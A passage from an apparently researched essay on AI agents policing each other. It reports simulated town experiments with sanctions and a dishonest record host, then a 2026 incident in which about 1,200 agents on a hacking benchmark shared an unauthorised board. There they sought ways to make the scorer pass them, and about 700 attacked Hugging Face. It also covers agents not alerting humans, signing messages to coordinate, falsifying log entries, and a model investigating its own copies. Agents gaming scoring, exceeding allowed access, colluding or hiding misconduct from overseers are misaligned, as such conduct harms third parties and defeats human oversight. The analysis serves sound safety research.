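| Witnesses, police station only | 17.8 | 43 | 17 | 28 |
| Signed records, police station only | 17.3 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| Witnesses, reports from anywhere | 15.4 | 50 | 21 | 15 |
| Signed records, reports from anywhere | 11.8 | 39 | 36 | 17 |

Signed records made reports far more likely to succeed, but no form of punishment clearly reduced crime compared with having no enforcement. When agents could report from anywhere, a sanctioned agent typically committed its next crime one game hour later. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in those runs and committed 86 per cent of the crimes.

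Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute this to Anchor's profile, because in its reasoning Anchor treated a report as more conflict, not as a loss. The payoffs could also explain it. A crime gained 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210, so crime lost influence on average only if at least 38 per cent of crimes led to a proven report. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so even if every report had been proven, an agent that cared only about influence would have gained by continuing. The experiment therefore can't show that AI agents ignore punishments large enough to outweigh the gains from cheating.

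The other nine agents committed 11 crimes with signed records, compared with 28 when reports could come from anywhere. Their prompts also told them that a reported crime was always proven, so the improvement may have come from the warning, the proof or both. Signing alone seems to have achieved little. In an earlier set of runs, agents signed every action but nobody used the records, and no run in either group was stable.

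The crimes against reporters resemble the intimidation that might keep A quiet about B. Hyland-Wood and colleagues call them retribution, but their totals don't show that reporting made an agent a target. Between 10 and 14 per cent of crimes in each enforcement condition were against reporters. If Anchor picked its victims at random from the other nine agents, each would suffer about 11 per cent of its crimes on average. Identifying retaliation would require comparing how often Anchor attacked the same agents before and after they reported it.

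Preventing crimes worked much better than punishing them. When the town's rules blocked the four criminal actions before they took effect, all 124 attempts across eight runs failed. An independent operator could similarly stop B's jobs at the agreed limit. It couldn't block misleading messages in the same way, because the rules can detect an action such as a punch but can't tell whether a message is a lie. Agents in the town could deceive each other freely, and the researchers didn't measure how often they did.

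Punishment worked better in other experiments. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite one by Wang and co-authors in which agents committed fewer simulated crimes when they perceived the punishment as more severe. In another, by Vallinder and Hughes, costly punishment helped agents built on one model keep cooperating. But in Ng and Shen's market of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than either costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

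### When the record-keeper cheats

In the earlier studies, an honest program kept the town's records and judged every report. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' last study comes closest to rivals checking each other. They divided the agents among three organisations, and the one that included Anchor hosted the records, blocked crimes and judged reports.

No crimes occurred in the five runs with an honest host. In another five, the researchers' scripts made the host allow its agents' crimes, delete them from the log and file false reports against the other two organisations' agents. Anchor committed 71 crimes. None of the agents' 42 complaints succeeded, but each of the 55 false reports led to a sanction against an innocent agent.

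The researchers then replaced the host with a signed record that every organisation held and checked. An action from one organisation took effect only if all the others accepted it. A report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's could find the signed entry. In five runs, the same attempts to cheat produced no crimes and no false convictions.

These rules suit three organisations better than two. With only two, if A accused B, the only organisation left to judge the report would be A's own. A and B would need an outsider to confirm that the entry existed and carried B's signature.

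The agents did little about the dishonest host. Agents in the two honest organisations made 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though none had succeeded. No agent proposed expelling a member of the host's organisation, although the rules allowed it. A and B might likewise keep using a broken reporting system unless somebody outside it checked the results.

Two of the three researchers designed the shared-record system, and all three designed the rules that run on it. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which reduces the risk of bias. The agents couldn't attack the record system, so the study doesn't show how secure it is. Each condition had only three to five runs, and results varied widely between runs with identical rules.

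### 1,200 agents and no warning to humans

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, capable agents could see each other's misconduct, but nobody had told them to report it. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and about 1,200 of them came to share an unauthorised message board, where they looked for ways to make the scoring program pass them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

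Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, including their private reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. More than 90 per cent of the agents already established on the board when the attack began soon joined it. One agent's stated reason for continuing was "task impossible, peers doing it".

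A few agents did object:

- One concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and decided to stay out of the attack.
- One decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but went on using stolen credentials.
- One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that cast the veto probably took part in the attack itself.

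None of the agents alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only between three and six that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, or saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Others posted their concerns on the message board, where the other participants in the attack would read them.

The 1,200 agents were far from independent. About 95 per cent of those in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. If each agent had independently had a 0.25 per cent chance of alerting someone, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance that none of them did. Drexler's argument that large groups can't keep secrets is weakest when, as here, the members are mostly copies of one model. Using more copies of the same model as monitors may therefore add very little protection.

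The incident is weaker evidence about A and B, because these agents had similar goals and no reward for reporting. One OpenAI researcher also noted that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so a bounty large enough to persuade a self-interested system to report might not have persuaded these agents.

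The agents developed ways to check each other, but used them to coordinate the misconduct. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began publishing cryptographic keys, and they had signed 429 messages by 13 July. Some checked the signatures carefully, while at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. The agents also let one another veto risky plans. One announced a plan and went ahead when nobody had objected after about 40 seconds.

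Humans had to uncover the misconduct. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compare the case with another from 2026, in which the UK AI Security Institute found that runs of one model were coordinating through public code repositories. Security teams detected the first, and a human maintainer's refusal exposed the second. Such behaviour can change quickly from one model to the next. When Anthropic replayed the second incident, newer Claude models began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of runs, compared with 83 per cent for the model involved.

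### Relying on AI to investigate AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words, so Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They were therefore relying on a model to report on an attack that copies of it had taken part in.

They trusted the model only as far as they could check its work. For example, they reconstructed when each action took place and asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. They also had the model search for the agent that wrote each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more, which suggested that few relevant agents were missing from the transcripts.

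The investigators had no known answers to check against when they asked about motives and deception. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The model also made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. They believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no human could have read so much in six days.

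The logs were not entirely reliable. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained false entries that the agents had created while testing ways to fool the scoring program. An early search for deception missed these transcripts. A later one found the 96 but missed several others that the investigators knew about. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

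The investigators also had their own incentives. METR took no payment, but it depends on good relations with AI companies, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

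They found no specific case in which GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. But it had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted. Reading the transcripts might have prompted it to do so again, and they were not confident that they would have noticed.
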